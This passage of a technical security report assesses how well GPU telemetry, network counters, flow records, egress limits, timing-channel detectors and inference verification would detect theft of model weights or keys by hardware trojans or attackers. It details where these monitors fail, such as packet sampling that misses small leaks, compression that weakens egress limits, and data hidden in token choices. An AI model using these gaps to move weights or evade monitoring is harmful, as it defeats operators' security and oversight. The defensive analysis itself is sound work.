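All four attacks change what the GPU visibly does, because they run different code, skip code or flood the memory with requests. A trojan that copied weights already passing through the chip would not change the number of instructions or memory accesses. A trojan that fetched the weights itself might raise the memory counts, but only if its requests passed the counters. The group tested no trojans and assumed that the counters were trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable when the attacker is another user, but much less so when the attacker helped make the chip.

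The monitor can read counters only for kernels that run in its own software context, so a cloud provider would need the customer's cooperation. Operators also often switch off access to these counters because one user can use them to spy on another.

### A simulated theft on an L40S

Benda and colleagues came closer to testing a data leak. Besides idling and training, their L40S ran four other workloads, including one meant to imitate the theft of model weights. This workload repeatedly copied a 1-gigabyte block from the GPU's memory to the server's memory and did no calculations. The group ran each workload for five minutes and read 20 measurements ten times a second, including the amount of data the GPU sent over PCIe, its connection to the rest of the server.

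| Workload | Average power | Time processor cores were busy | Data sent over PCIe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated weight copying | 33.6 W | 0% | 603 KB/s |
| Inference | under 90 W | 0% | 627 KB/s |
| Simulated cryptomining | 87.2 W | 0% | 41 KB/s |
| Rowhammer | 237 W | 100% | 752 KB/s |

The copying drew less power than the idle GPU, which averaged 44.6 watts. Its PCIe reading was close to that of ordinary inference. Benda and colleagues say that neither measurement alone is enough to identify the copying, but that it was the only one of the six workloads to combine very low power with busy PCIe traffic.

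The PCIe figure is implausibly low. At 603 kilobytes a second, the GPU would have sent about 181 megabytes in five minutes, less than a fifth of a single 1-gigabyte copy. A modern PCIe connection can move a gigabyte in well under a second, so a loop of such copies should have produced a reading thousands of times higher. The counter apparently missed nearly all of the copying, unless the copying program was barely running. Either way, the experiment is not evidence that this counter would reveal a large transfer.

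The low power is probably not good evidence of theft either. It may be better explained by the clock speed, which stayed at 210 megahertz during the copying but jumped between 0 and 1,755 megahertz at idle. Benda and colleagues attribute the low power to the lack of calculations, but an idle GPU isn't calculating either. The group also says it tested several L40S GPUs, so part of the 11-watt gap could be a difference between chips.

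The experiment also ran the copying on a GPU that was doing nothing else. On a GPU that was training a model, the power would be near 350 watts with or without the copying, so the "very low power" half of the signature would disappear. The group kept other users off the GPU because, in earlier runs on shared machines, other people's jobs had pushed utilization to 99% in readings meant to show an idle GPU. A datacenter can't clear a GPU of other jobs every time it wants to check for data theft.

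The simulated miner has a similar problem. It ran the same matrix multiplication as the training workload, but it drew a quarter of the power and the counter never showed the cores as busy. Benda and colleagues attribute this to a difference in scheduling and treat low power with idle counter readings as typical of mining. Without a test of real mining software, the pattern might just as easily be peculiar to that run.

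The results show that the averages of six very different workloads differ, but don't include a false alarm rate for a mixture of ordinary jobs. Benda and colleagues concede that this kind of monitoring may miss "stealthy, low-footprint threats like passive data exfiltration or silent backdoors".

### Fast changes in power

Routine telemetry can miss a large signal if the signal changes fast enough. Ji and colleagues used software to make GPUs switch rapidly between high and low power, as an attacker might do to disturb the local electricity supply. A purpose-built program made an A100's power swing by 135 watts at up to 5,000 hertz. A version hidden inside an ordinary training job produced swings of 215 watts at up to 3,000 hertz.

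These swings are much larger than the 5 or 20 watts in the earlier examples, but the A100's sensor averages power over 25 milliseconds. By the earlier averaging formula, a reading would include at most about 0.3 watts of the 135-watt swing and 0.9 watts of the 215-watt swing.

No detector existed for this attack, so the group trained a simple classifier on four sets of measurements. The first contained only power readings. The second added NVML's other measurements, such as how busy the GPU was, and the third also included the detailed counters that *ShadowScope* uses. The fourth came from electromagnetic sensing of the power line and the GPU's voltage regulators. The classifier had only limited success with routine telemetry, and the version of the attack hidden in a training job was consistently harder to detect than the purpose-built program. It did much better with electromagnetic sensing.

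The attack uses software rather than a hardware trojan, but it can also carry data. In a separate test, it sent a 50-bit message at 100 bits a second to an antenna close to the machine, and the message arrived without errors. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key would take under three seconds, and sending a one-terabyte model would take about 2,500 years. A defender who relied on NVML alone could therefore miss the theft of a key through power swings of more than 100 watts.

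A sensor can pick up a GPU's activity through a computer's USB or HDMI port, without being on the GPU's power cable. Arefin and Serwadda (2024), in *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights*, plugged a small current sensor into one of these ports and took up to 350,000 readings a second. The GPU shares a power supply with the ports, and its activity disturbed the readings enough for a classifier to tell which family of neural network was running. They suggest that owners could use such a device to look for malware, including malware that steals data, but they tested it only as an attack.

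### Hidden mining and hidden training

Researchers have more evidence about two other activities that people hide on computers, cryptocurrency mining and AI training. Criminals mine on other people's machines because the owners pay for the electricity. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) notes that many detectors accurately identify this kind of mining from processor and memory use. A miner can evade them by working more slowly or running other tasks at the same time. But slowing down reduces the miner's earnings, and the miner can't easily change the calculation, because the cryptocurrency's rules fix it.

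Hidden training concerns governments that might want to limit or register large training runs. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) asked whether routine telemetry could be used to detect when a GPU was training a model. They took nine NVML measurements once a second, including power, temperature, clock speeds and PCIe traffic, during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from laptop GPUs to the B200. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and 36 cryptomining runs.

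The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs as training. It was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with 30. A classifier trained on one datacenter GPU model was usually more than 90% accurate on a different one, but results from consumer cards transferred badly.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to beat their own classifier. They disguised training as mining or inference, mixed it with other work, slowed the clock and split jobs across GPUs. After each round, they retrained the classifier on the new tricks. To simulate an attacker using a new kind of trick, they tested each of 20 families of tricks on a classifier trained without that family. The average accuracy was 92.2%, but on the hardest disguised workloads it was between 43% and 87%.

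These are good results for readings taken once a second, and they show that coarse telemetry can identify a GPU's main activity. A trojan would add only a little work to a legitimate job, and the classifier had no examples of that. Training is also easier to detect because the GPU must spend a minimum amount of energy on the arithmetic, and calculating gradients takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model forwards. A trojan that leaks a key over several days has no comparable minimum, and unlike a miner it loses nothing of value by running slowly.

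A false alarm rate of 3.06% would also be too high for a large fleet, and the method depends on nobody having tampered with the NVML readings.

### Comparing GPUs in the same job

In large training jobs where each GPU holds a full copy of the model, many GPUs do nearly identical work at the same moment. An operator could compare these GPUs with each other, an option most of these experiments lacked, instead of relying on a golden reference or a formula for how much power the work should use.

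The reading from one GPU is roughly a sum:

reading = power of the shared work + the chip's own constant offset + private noise + trojan

Subtracting the average power of the other GPUs from one GPU's power cancels the power used by shared work, including its unpredictable parts. In a server with eight GPUs, the average of the other seven adds some noise, which increases the GPU's private noise by a factor of √(1 + 1/7), or about 7%.

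Suppose a formula for the expected power leaves 10 watts of noise, but only 3 watts is private to each GPU. After the subtraction, about 3.2 watts remain. By the earlier detection formulas, finding a 1-watt signal with an unknown pattern would then take about 9 minutes instead of 14 hours, given ten independent readings a second. The 3-watt figure is invented, and the advantage depends heavily on it. Nobody seems to have measured private noise on datacenter GPUs for this purpose.

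Several things would increase the private noise. GPUs that hold different layers of a model reach their power peaks one after another, so a monitor can only compare GPUs with the same role. GPUs at different temperatures also run at different clock speeds. On an A100 or H100, the sensor's instantaneous reading covers only a quarter of the time, and each GPU's sensor starts its cycle separately. Two GPUs with the same power draw could therefore report values hundreds of watts apart if one sensor sampled during a calculation and the other during the wait that followed. One-second averages would mostly avoid this, but they would also remove any fast signal.

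The constant offsets are large compared with the power a small trojan would draw. Wang and colleagues, for example, found a 48-watt gap between idle H100 servers. A monitor can learn each GPU's usual offset, but then only a trojan that activates afterward would stand out.

The comparison also depends on how many of the GPUs are infected. Suppose the trojan draws 5 watts and the operator has somehow removed the offsets unrelated to it. If one GPU in eight carries the trojan, that GPU draws about 4.4 watts more than the average of all eight. If four carry it, the operator finds two groups 5 watts apart and might suspect the higher one, but a difference between two production batches would look the same. If all eight carry it and draw the same extra power, that power cancels out along with the power used for the shared work, so the comparison can't reveal the trojan.

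If the infected GPUs leaked different parts of a model, their signals would follow different patterns and the subtraction would cancel less of them. Each GPU would be left with a little extra noise of its own. That still wouldn't help much without a clean group to compare them with, because the operator couldn't tell that the noise was too high.

If a job mixed GPUs from different production runs, comparing them could expose a trojan added at the factory during one run, but not one that was in the design from the start.

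### Why nobody has tested the real thing

Outsiders can't add circuits to a commercial GPU, and making a comparable chip just to infect it would be extremely expensive. Researchers have therefore built leaking trojans on FPGAs and small encryption chips, which do one simple job, and have used software to imitate attacks on GPUs. The version of Ji and colleagues' attack that ran inside a training job comes closest to a hidden signal in a busy accelerator. Routine telemetry was poor at detecting it, despite power swings of up to 215 watts on an A100.

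An operator could run a fairer test without a trojan. One team would add a small known load, between 1 and 20 watts, to a few GPUs in a real training job. A second team would try to find those GPUs from the telemetry, without knowing whether there were any. Over enough jobs, this would give a detection rate and a false alarm rate for each size of load, which are missing from all the GPU experiments above. The test would suit power readings better than activity counters, because the counters would register the ordinary instructions that make up the extra load but might not register a trojan's own circuits at all.

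## Would link counters and network flow records show extra traffic?

Infrequent logging does less harm to traffic records than to power records. A GPU's power fluctuates constantly and a sensor can only estimate it, whereas a network counter adds up every byte. An operator who reads the counter once an hour can't tell when each byte went through, but still gets the total since the last reading.

A GPU usually has two kinds of link. PCIe connects it to the rest of the server, and NVLink connects it directly to other NVIDIA GPUs. Data leaving the datacenter over the network has to pass from the GPU to a network card, through switches, and out of the protected network. An operator can count it at each of these points.

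### Counters on the GPU

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reports how fast each GPU sends and receives data over both links. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, it takes one reading a second by default and at most ten. Each reading is an average, so a gigabyte sent in a short burst looks the same as a gigabyte spread over the whole second. A defender can still calculate the total by multiplying the average rate by the time between readings.

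This works only if the readings leave no gaps. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter* describes a tool that sends DCGM's readings to an operator's monitoring system, by default every 30 seconds. If each reading covered only the latest second, the log would miss 29 of every 30 seconds. Running totals avoid this problem, and NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists them for PCIe and for NVLink from its fifth generation onward. AMD's GPUs also have a running total for PCIe, according to AMD's *XGMI, PCIe, and SDMA metrics sampling and monitoring*.

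NVIDIA's older PCIe reading can miss most of a transfer. Wassermann and colleagues logged it every 90 seconds alongside the newer NVML counters, which add up traffic continuously. When a program moved data to and from the GPU, the newer counters showed averages of 13 megabytes a second sent and 22 received, about 1.2 and 2 gigabytes in total, while the older reading never rose above 1 megabyte a second. The PCIe figures in the L40S theft experiment were also far too low, so an operator should test a counter with a transfer of known size before relying on it.

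### Counters on switches

Many AI clusters use InfiniBand, a network designed for fast transfers between servers. Each InfiniBand port has counters for the bytes and packets it sends and receives, according to NVIDIA's *High-Frequency (Primary) Telemetry Fields*. NVIDIA's management software reads these counters every 30 seconds by default but adds to its stored history only every five minutes, according to NVIDIA's *Telemetry*. Storing every 30-second reading from 8,000 ports would take about 70 gigabytes a month, which is very little for a datacenter.

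These intervals are much longer than the bursts in training traffic. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes GPUs exchanging messages of a few megabytes, each taking on the order of ten microseconds. *SAKURAONE* (2026), which studies a Japanese AI cluster using network logs taken once a minute, warns that its figures may understate peak demand for this reason.

Some Ethernet switches can count much faster. NVIDIA's *High Frequency Telemetry* covers switches that read their byte counters every 100 microseconds to 12.75 milliseconds. At the fastest setting, one counter on one port produces about 90 megabytes of data in ten seconds. For 8,000 ports, that would be

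9 MB per second × 8,000 ports × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.2 million GB per day

A streaming session also lasts at most an hour, and then someone has to restart it. The feature is practical for investigating a suspect server, but not for watching a whole cluster all the time.

Fast counting would help because training traffic stops and starts. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) found that dense GPT-style models, in which every token uses all the weights, send data in a regular on-off pattern. There should be almost no traffic during the off periods. A connection of 800 gigabits a second can carry 10 megabytes in 100 microseconds, so an extra megabyte sent during an off period would use a tenth of the capacity in a 100-microsecond reading, but only one part in three million in a 30-second reading.

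### Packet samples and flow records

A port counter doesn't record where the data went. Operators get that information from packet samples or flow records. With sFlow, a common sampling method, a switch picks packets at random, for example one in every 10,000, and sends their headers to a central collector. The headers contain the source and destination addresses.

A flow record gives the endpoints of one network conversation, its start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes it carried, but not their contents. The two main formats are NetFlow, which Cisco developed, and IPFIX, an internet standard based on NetFlow. Some devices build flow records from sampled packets, so they can miss short conversations. For long conversations, devices create a new record at regular intervals, often every few minutes.

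Flow records can also help an operator who doesn't know what a customer's job is doing. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes software that uses network flows alone to reconstruct when each iteration of a training job began and ended, and flags iterations that take too long. The software is designed to detect slow hardware rather than theft, but a cloud provider without access to job logs could use the same timeline to work out when traffic should be flowing.

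Link counters and network flow records each cover only part of the cluster. Servers often exchange data by RDMA, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving its main processor. *The Life of a Token* (2026) notes that the Ethernet version of RDMA puts this data inside ordinary internet packets, which standard tools can inspect. NVLink traffic doesn't use such packets, so a defender has to rely on link counters to monitor it.

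### How much a training job should send

Operators can often calculate how many bytes a job should send, which is the strongest reason to count them. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* reports that a dense model's design and the way the job divides it among GPUs precisely determine the traffic volume before the job runs. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary cloud datacenters, where traffic is predictable overall but random in detail.

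The standard example is a ring all-reduce, a collective operation that sums gradients across GPUs. Suppose n GPUs each hold D bytes of gradients. They form a ring, and each GPU divides its data into n equal pieces of D/n bytes.

In the first half of the operation, every GPU sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to that piece and passes the result on. After n − 1 steps, each GPU holds one finished piece of the sum. In the second half, the GPUs pass the finished pieces around the ring, which takes another n − 1 steps. The total that each GPU sends is

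bytes sent per GPU = 2(n − 1) × D/n

For 10 gigabytes of gradients and 8 GPUs, this is 2 × 7 × 1.25, or 17.5 gigabytes. A trojan that sent an extra megabyte during the operation would raise the total by about 0.006%.

A power monitor could not detect such a small change in a GPU's power, because the median error in Wang and colleagues' power estimates was nearly 500 times as large. A byte counter has no comparable noise, so an operator who could account for every legitimate byte could detect even one extra megabyte.

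GPUs in the same ring are also easier to compare by traffic than by power, because they all send the same amount and manufacturing differences don't change a gradient's size in bytes. If one GPU sends 17.501 gigabytes and the other seven send 17.5, the operator has good reason to inspect it. As with power, the comparison fails if every GPU carries the trojan and sends the same extra amount.

The operator needs to know how the gradients are summed. NVIDIA's communication software can use methods other than a ring, and some switches can add up the gradients themselves, which roughly halves the amount each GPU sends. A monitor's traffic estimate based on a ring would then be off by gigabytes.

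### Headers and retransmissions

Real networks carry more than the data itself. *The Life of a Token* puts the overhead of RDMA at a few percent for large messages under good conditions. According to the paper, the total also depends on packet size, congestion control, retransmissions and other details, and a calculated volume is only a baseline.

A few percent of 17.5 gigabytes is hundreds of megabytes, which would easily hide one extra megabyte. Much of the overhead is predictable, however. On Ethernet, a typical RDMA packet carries 4,096 bytes of data and about 62 bytes of headers and checksums. Sending 17.5 gigabytes takes about 4.3 million packets, so the overhead is

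4.3 million packets × 62 bytes ≈ 265 MB

Switch ports count packets as well as bytes, so a monitor can calculate this amount and subtract it. But the calculation has to be exact. Some networks add a 4-byte tag to each packet, and omitting these tags from the calculation would leave 17 megabytes of traffic unexplained.

NVIDIA's manual is unclear about whether the NVLink counters include protocol headers. *Profiling* describes the rates as excluding headers, while *Field Identifiers* describes the same counters as including them. An operator could settle this by sending a known amount of data over the link and reading the counter.

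Retransmissions are harder to predict because they depend on faults and congestion. If the network resent one packet in every 10,000, the 17.5-gigabyte exchange would grow by about 1.8 megabytes. GPUs have counters for how often PCIe and NVLink resend data, and a monitor could use them to explain some of the excess. But the counters record the number of resends rather than the number of bytes resent, so the correction would be approximate.

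The timing of readings also causes an error, but it matters less over time. Suppose the job repeats its 17.5-gigabyte exchange every ten seconds. If the monitor reads the counter in the middle of an exchange, the total can differ from the calculated volume by up to 17.5 gigabytes. A trojan that added a megabyte to every exchange would send 8.6 gigabytes in a day, which this error could hide. After ten days it would have sent 86 gigabytes, while the timing error would still be at most 17.5 gigabytes. Measuring for longer doesn't help with errors in the header calculation, because they grow with the traffic.

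### Shared switches, storage and unpredictable models

When several jobs share a switch, an operator may not be able to separate their traffic. *SAKURAONE* examined two jobs using counters that covered whole groups of servers. One job ran across two groups, but counters were available for only one of them. The other shared its group with a smaller job, which inflated the totals. Counters on a single server's port avoid much of this confusion if the server runs one job at a time.

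Servers also read training data from storage and write checkpoints to it. The operator knows the size of a checkpoint in advance, and storage systems keep their own logs of what they send and receive. The operator can therefore subtract most of this traffic, but must combine records from different systems.

Mixture-of-experts models produce less predictable traffic than dense ones. They contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different GPUs, so the traffic depends on which experts receive each token. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) notes that the volume of these exchanges therefore changes over time. In a large model, the data for one token might be 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, or about 16 kilobytes. Sending 61 more tokens than expected to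 an expert on another GPU would then add about a megabyte of traffic.

This traffic can't be calculated in advance, but a monitor could still account for it afterwards if the job logged how many tokens went to each expert. A more general solution would be to record every transfer that the software requests. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes communication software that does something similar. To find failing links, it uses the start and end times of individual messages to measure each network card's performance at microsecond intervals. A defender could compare the bytes the software asked the network card to send with the bytes the switch received. A trojan that sent its own data without going through the software would increase the bytes received but not the bytes requested. Nobody seems to have tested this as a way to find a trojan.

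The same comparison could work for inference, where user requests determine the traffic. A server that answers in text sends very little data to its users, so an operator can log the size of every answer. Traffic inside the cluster is much heavier and varies with the number and length of requests.

### From the internal network to the outside

Extra traffic between two GPUs in the same datacenter is suspicious, but it doesn't carry data out of the datacenter. In the Meta cluster that Ardestani and colleagues describe, each GPU has 800 gigabits a second of capacity on a back-end network for exchanging data with other GPUs, and 200 gigabits a second on a separate front-end network for general connectivity. If the back-end network has no outside connection, stolen data has to reach the front-end network to get out.

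Most front-end traffic also stays inside the datacenter. The front-end capacity for 83,000 GPUs totals 16.6 million gigabits a second, far more than any datacenter's connection to the outside world. A defender looking for data theft should therefore keep separate records of outbound traffic, which is much smaller in volume and easier to examine in detail.

Suppose a trojan sends a one-terabyte model out through one GPU's front-end connection in a day. The average rate is

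8 trillion bits ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 93 million bits per second

This is 93 megabits a second, or about 0.05% of a 200-gigabit connection. Nobody would notice it on a graph of the connection's traffic. If the GPU normally used 5% of the connection to load data and save checkpoints, the theft would raise the GPU's traffic by less than 1%.

The transfer would nevertheless leave plenty of evidence. At 1,500 bytes per packet, a terabyte takes about 667 million packets. A switch that sampled one in 10,000 would record about 67,000 of them, enough for the operator to estimate the transfer's size to within about 0.4%. Unsampled flow records would show the full terabyte and its destination address.

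Smaller transfers can escape sampling altogether. If a transfer has m packets, the chance that a switch samples none of them is

chance of no sample = (1 − 1/10,000)^m

| Data sent | Packets | Expected samples | Chance of no sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 1 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| 1 MB | 667 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 100 MB | 67,000 | 7 | 0.1% |
| 1 TB | 667 million | 67,000 | practically zero |

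Packet sampling would almost certainly record some of the traffic from the theft of a large model but miss the theft of a key. Even the model theft might go unrecognised, because the 67,000 samples would be mixed with millions of others from normal work, and a terabyte is an ordinary amount of data for an AI company to move. If a thousand infected GPUs each sent a different gigabyte to a different address, no single flow would look large.

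### Destination lists

A training cluster needs few outside connections, perhaps to a storage service and a source of software updates. An operator can list those addresses in advance and treat anything sent elsewhere as suspicious, whatever its size, without having to judge what traffic is normal. A firewall can also block it.

With such a list, one packet is enough to raise an alarm, provided the operator uses unsampled flow records or logs every blocked connection. A key sent in a single packet would therefore be much easier to detect. False alarms would come from causes such as a mistyped address or a new software tool, which are easier to investigate than an unexplained 5-watt rise in power.

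A list of approved addresses does not protect against data sent to an address on the list. Many companies store data with large cloud providers, and an attacker might rent storage from the same provider, behind the same range of addresses. The list would have to identify the company's own account, which a network address alone may not do.

Inference servers are a bigger problem because their purpose is to send data to customers. A public service can't list every customer's address, and an attacker can become a customer.

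### Egress limits

Where the operator can't restrict the destination, it can restrict the amount. An egress limit caps how much data may leave in a given time, so that stealing a model takes long enough for someone to notice. The shortest possible time for a theft is

time = size of the stolen data ÷ data allowed out per day

With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte model would take at least 100 days to leak. The limit works even if the operator doesn't recognise any of the stolen data, but it has to cover every route out of the network. If ten clusters each held a copy of the model and had their own 10-gigabyte limit, infected chips in all ten could leak different parts and finish in ten days.

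A service that sends only text can have a very low limit on outgoing data. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text, or 30 kilobytes. That totals 3 terabytes a day, about 0.14% of the capacity of one of Meta's 200-gigabit connections. Real services send some other data with the text, but an extra terabyte a day would still probably be conspicuous. If every user also received one 1.5-megabyte image a day, however, the total would be about 153 terabytes, and an extra terabyte would raise it by less than 1%.

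Brown and colleagues therefore suggest limiting transfers inside the datacenter as well. The servers that hold the language model's weights could send only text to a separate system that produces images or speech. The limit on those servers could then stay low, even if the service as a whole sent out a lot of video.

### How compression weakens the limits

An attacker who compresses the weights before sending them has less data to get past the limit. Companies already compress models by a factor of two or four to run them more cheaply, but those models have to work immediately. An attacker can accept much more damage to the weights and repair the model later with additional training, which costs far less than training a new one.

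Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models. They replaced groups of weights with the closest match from a short list of patterns, then retrained the damaged models. Their main measure was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

The model with 1.5 billion weights scored 56.5% before compression. Cutting the usual 16 bits per weight to 1.15 made it about 14 times smaller, and it scored 54.9% after retraining. At 0.58 bits per weight, about 28 times smaller than the original, it still scored 48.4%.

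The model with 7 billion weights did worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% when compressed about 5 times, and to 48.5% at about 11 times. It had only a twentieth as much retraining, which may explain the difference. The group's highest figure, a compression of 160 times for a model with 70 billion weights, is based only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. Nobody tested whether the compressed model worked. The evidence for compression of around 14 times with little damage therefore comes from one very small model.

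The group also estimated how long a theft from a public AI service would take. In the scenario, the attacker has broken into the server and controls up to 200,000 user accounts. The stolen weights leave inside the answers to those accounts and take up as much as a tenth of the data. The time in days is

time = (model size × compression ratio) ÷ (data per user per day × accounts × hidden share)

The group's example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, compressed to 1/32 of its size. With the largest number of accounts and the largest hidden share, the formula gives these times:

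| What each user receives | Without compression | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance each day that someone discovers the theft. Under that assumption, compression raises the attacker's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.25% to 83% in the text-only case. The daily chance is a guess, and they acknowledge that their model ignores how heavier activity might make discovery more likely. Whatever the true figure, a limit based on the uncompressed size of the weights protects them for only a fraction of the intended time. If an attacker could compress the one-terabyte model by a factor of 16, the 10-gigabyte daily limit would protect it for about six days instead of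 100.

Compression also makes the earlier example harder to spot. Sending the model in a day would take 5.8 megabits a second instead of 93, and a switch would sample about 4,200 packets instead of 67,000.

A hardware trojan probably couldn't compress a model this well. The method has to search through large groups of weights for common patterns, and Brown and colleagues note that a defender might detect that work even when an attacker does it in software. A small circuit would have to use the GPU's arithmetic units for the search, which would draw extra power and slow down the real job. Rounding each weight to fewer bits takes much less work, so compression of about four times is a more realistic assumption for a trojan. At that compression, the 10-gigabyte limit would hold for 25 days.

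When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced preliminary egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. It argued that the large size of the weights gives the defender an advantage, and said it expected to lower the limits until a thief would struggle to get a model out before being detected. The announcement didn't give the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. No such limit would stop a trojan from leaking a 256-bit key, which is smaller than almost any answer the service sends.

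## What if the data is hidden inside traffic that should be there?

If a trojan hides data in packets that the datacenter would send anyway, the addresses, times and totals in the flow records don't have to change. The Wi-Fi trojan from the Sorbonne group worked this way, hiding a stolen byte in each frame the device was already sending. An egress limit still caps the hidden data because it caps total traffic, but to find that data the operator has to examine the packets' headers, timing or contents.

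### Packet headers

Some header fields go unused in most packets, and others can take many values without affecting delivery, so a sender can hide data in them. Detectors look for fields whose values follow an unusual pattern. *Hiding the Trees in the Forest* (2026) describes a detector that calculates several statistics for each field, including entropy (a measure of how random the values are), and passes them to a classifier.

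A detector like this needs the headers themselves. Flow records keep only a few header fields. Packet samples keep the whole header, but perhaps for only one packet in 10,000. If a trojan hid one byte in each packet, leaking a 256-bit key would take 32 packets, and there would be a 99.7% chance that the switch sampled none of them. Leaking a one-terabyte model would take a trillion packets, of which the switch would sample about 100 million. Those samples would contain evidence of the leak, but someone would have to examine the right field to find it.

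Recording all network traffic is expensive. A 200-gigabit-per-second connection at full speed carries about 2.2 million gigabytes a day, so operators probably capture full packets only for short investigations.

Removing the hidden data is easier than finding it. Many public services put a gateway between their servers and the internet. If the gateway ends each internal connection and builds new packets for the outside, data hidden in the original headers never leaves. A trojan in a GPU also has little control over headers, because the network card or the server's CPU normally writes them.

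### Packet timing

A trojan can also send data by slightly delaying some packets. A receiver who measures the gaps between packets can read the message, even though every header and byte is correct. A flow record that has only start and end times for 2,000 packets gives the average gap but none of the 1,999 individual gaps.

In *An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, Gianvecchio and Wang compared four statistical tests on samples of 2,000 packets. Some samples came from normal web and remote-login traffic, and others contained one of four known timing channels. They set each test to flag about 1% of normal samples.

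The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest difference between the distribution of gaps in a sample and the distribution in normal traffic. The regularity test checks whether the spread of the gaps stays suspiciously constant over time. The other two tests sort the gaps into bins, sized so that normal traffic fills them evenly, and calculate

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of gaps in each bin. The plain entropy test uses 65,536 bins and is sensitive to small changes in the distribution. The conditional entropy test uses five bins and measures how hard it is to predict each gap from the ones before it.

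| Test | Crude channel | Real gaps in a new order | Gaps from a statistical model | Small delays added to real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 100% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Regularity | 54% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Entropy | 100% | 2% | 55% | 100% |
| Conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 95% | 4% |

Reordering real gaps leaves their distribution the same as in normal traffic, so only the conditional entropy test reliably detected the change. With five bins, completely unpredictable gaps would score log₂ 5, or about 2.32. Normal web traffic averaged 1.96, because each gap is partly predictable from earlier ones, and the reordered gaps averaged 2.22.

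The regularity test failed because normal traffic varies so much. Normal web samples scored 35.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 36.6. The crude channel averaged only 0.33, but some normal samples scored about as low, so no threshold separated the two well.

Between them, the two entropy tests caught at least 95% of the samples from every channel. Each test also flagged about 1% of normal samples, so an operator who checked a million samples a day would get around 10,000 false alarms from each.

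Networks also add random delays of their own, called jitter. Jitter hardly affected the result of the experiment with small added delays, because the trojan-like delays were up to 20 milliseconds and the monitor was so close to the sender that a round trip took 0.3 milliseconds. An operator could also measure close to the source, but monitoring from farther away would be harder.

*Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) shows that jitter can badly affect a different timing detector, which looks for hidden extra computation in a training job shared between organisations. The detector raised no false alarms with up to 100 milliseconds of simulated jitter, but its false alarm rate was 50% at 200 milliseconds and 78% at 400. A version that learned each participant's usual timing missed one attack every time, because the attack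 added a small constant delay and the detector learned that too. Changing traffic in the cloud is another difficulty. *Real-Time Covert Timing Channel Detection in Networked Virtual Environments* argues that detectors trained on past traffic don't suit networks where normal behaviour keeps changing.

Timing channels can also use much smaller delays. In *PHY Covert Channels* (2014), Lee, Wang and Weatherspoon controlled the gaps between packets to less than a microsecond. Cornell University's *Making a covert channel on the Internet* (2014) reports that the channel carried more than 80 kilobits a second over thousands of miles of a research network, with fewer than 10% errors. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take about 3 milliseconds to leak and a one-terabyte model about three years. The researchers concluded that defenders would need hardware that monitors traffic in finer detail.

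At full speed on a 200-gigabit connection, a 1,500-byte packet passes in 60 nanoseconds. An 8-byte timestamp for every packet would add up to 11.5 terabytes a day, and routine telemetry contains nothing this detailed. Someone would also have to analyse the timestamps. *Real-Time GPU-based Timing Channel Detection using Entropy* proposes running the conditional entropy test on GPUs because networks have become so fast. The alternative is to disrupt the channel by adding random delays, but Gianvecchio and Wang note that this slows the system down.

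### Rerunning the model to check its answers

A language model can usually continue a sentence in several reasonable ways. An attacker who controls which continuation is chosen can use the choice to send data in an answer that reads normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the choice by repeating it.

For each token of the answer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. In a common method, the software then adds a random number to each score:

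chosen token = the one with the highest (score + temperature × random number)

Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness affects the choice of each token. The random numbers come from a formula with a starting value called the seed, so anyone who has the seed can generate the same numbers. For a given prompt, model and seed, each position should have only one correct token.

The check has five steps:

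1. A gateway logs every prompt and answer, the seed, and the versions of the model and software.
2. A trusted machine, the verifier, picks a random sample of the logged requests. The inference server must not be able to predict which ones.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and the complete answer through its own copy of the model. It gets the scores for every position in one pass, which is cheaper than writing a new answer.
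4. It regenerates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token the server should have chosen at each position.
5. Where the answer contains a different token, it estimates whether ordinary numerical variation could explain the mismatch.

The variation comes from rounding. A computer rounds after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a GPU may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once. If two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one the model picks. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched when a verifier used the same seed. Where they didn't match, there were usually only two or three possible tokens.

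The verifier can check a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But the operator needs the prompts, answers, seeds and exact software versions, and most services probably don't keep all of these.

### How much could still leak

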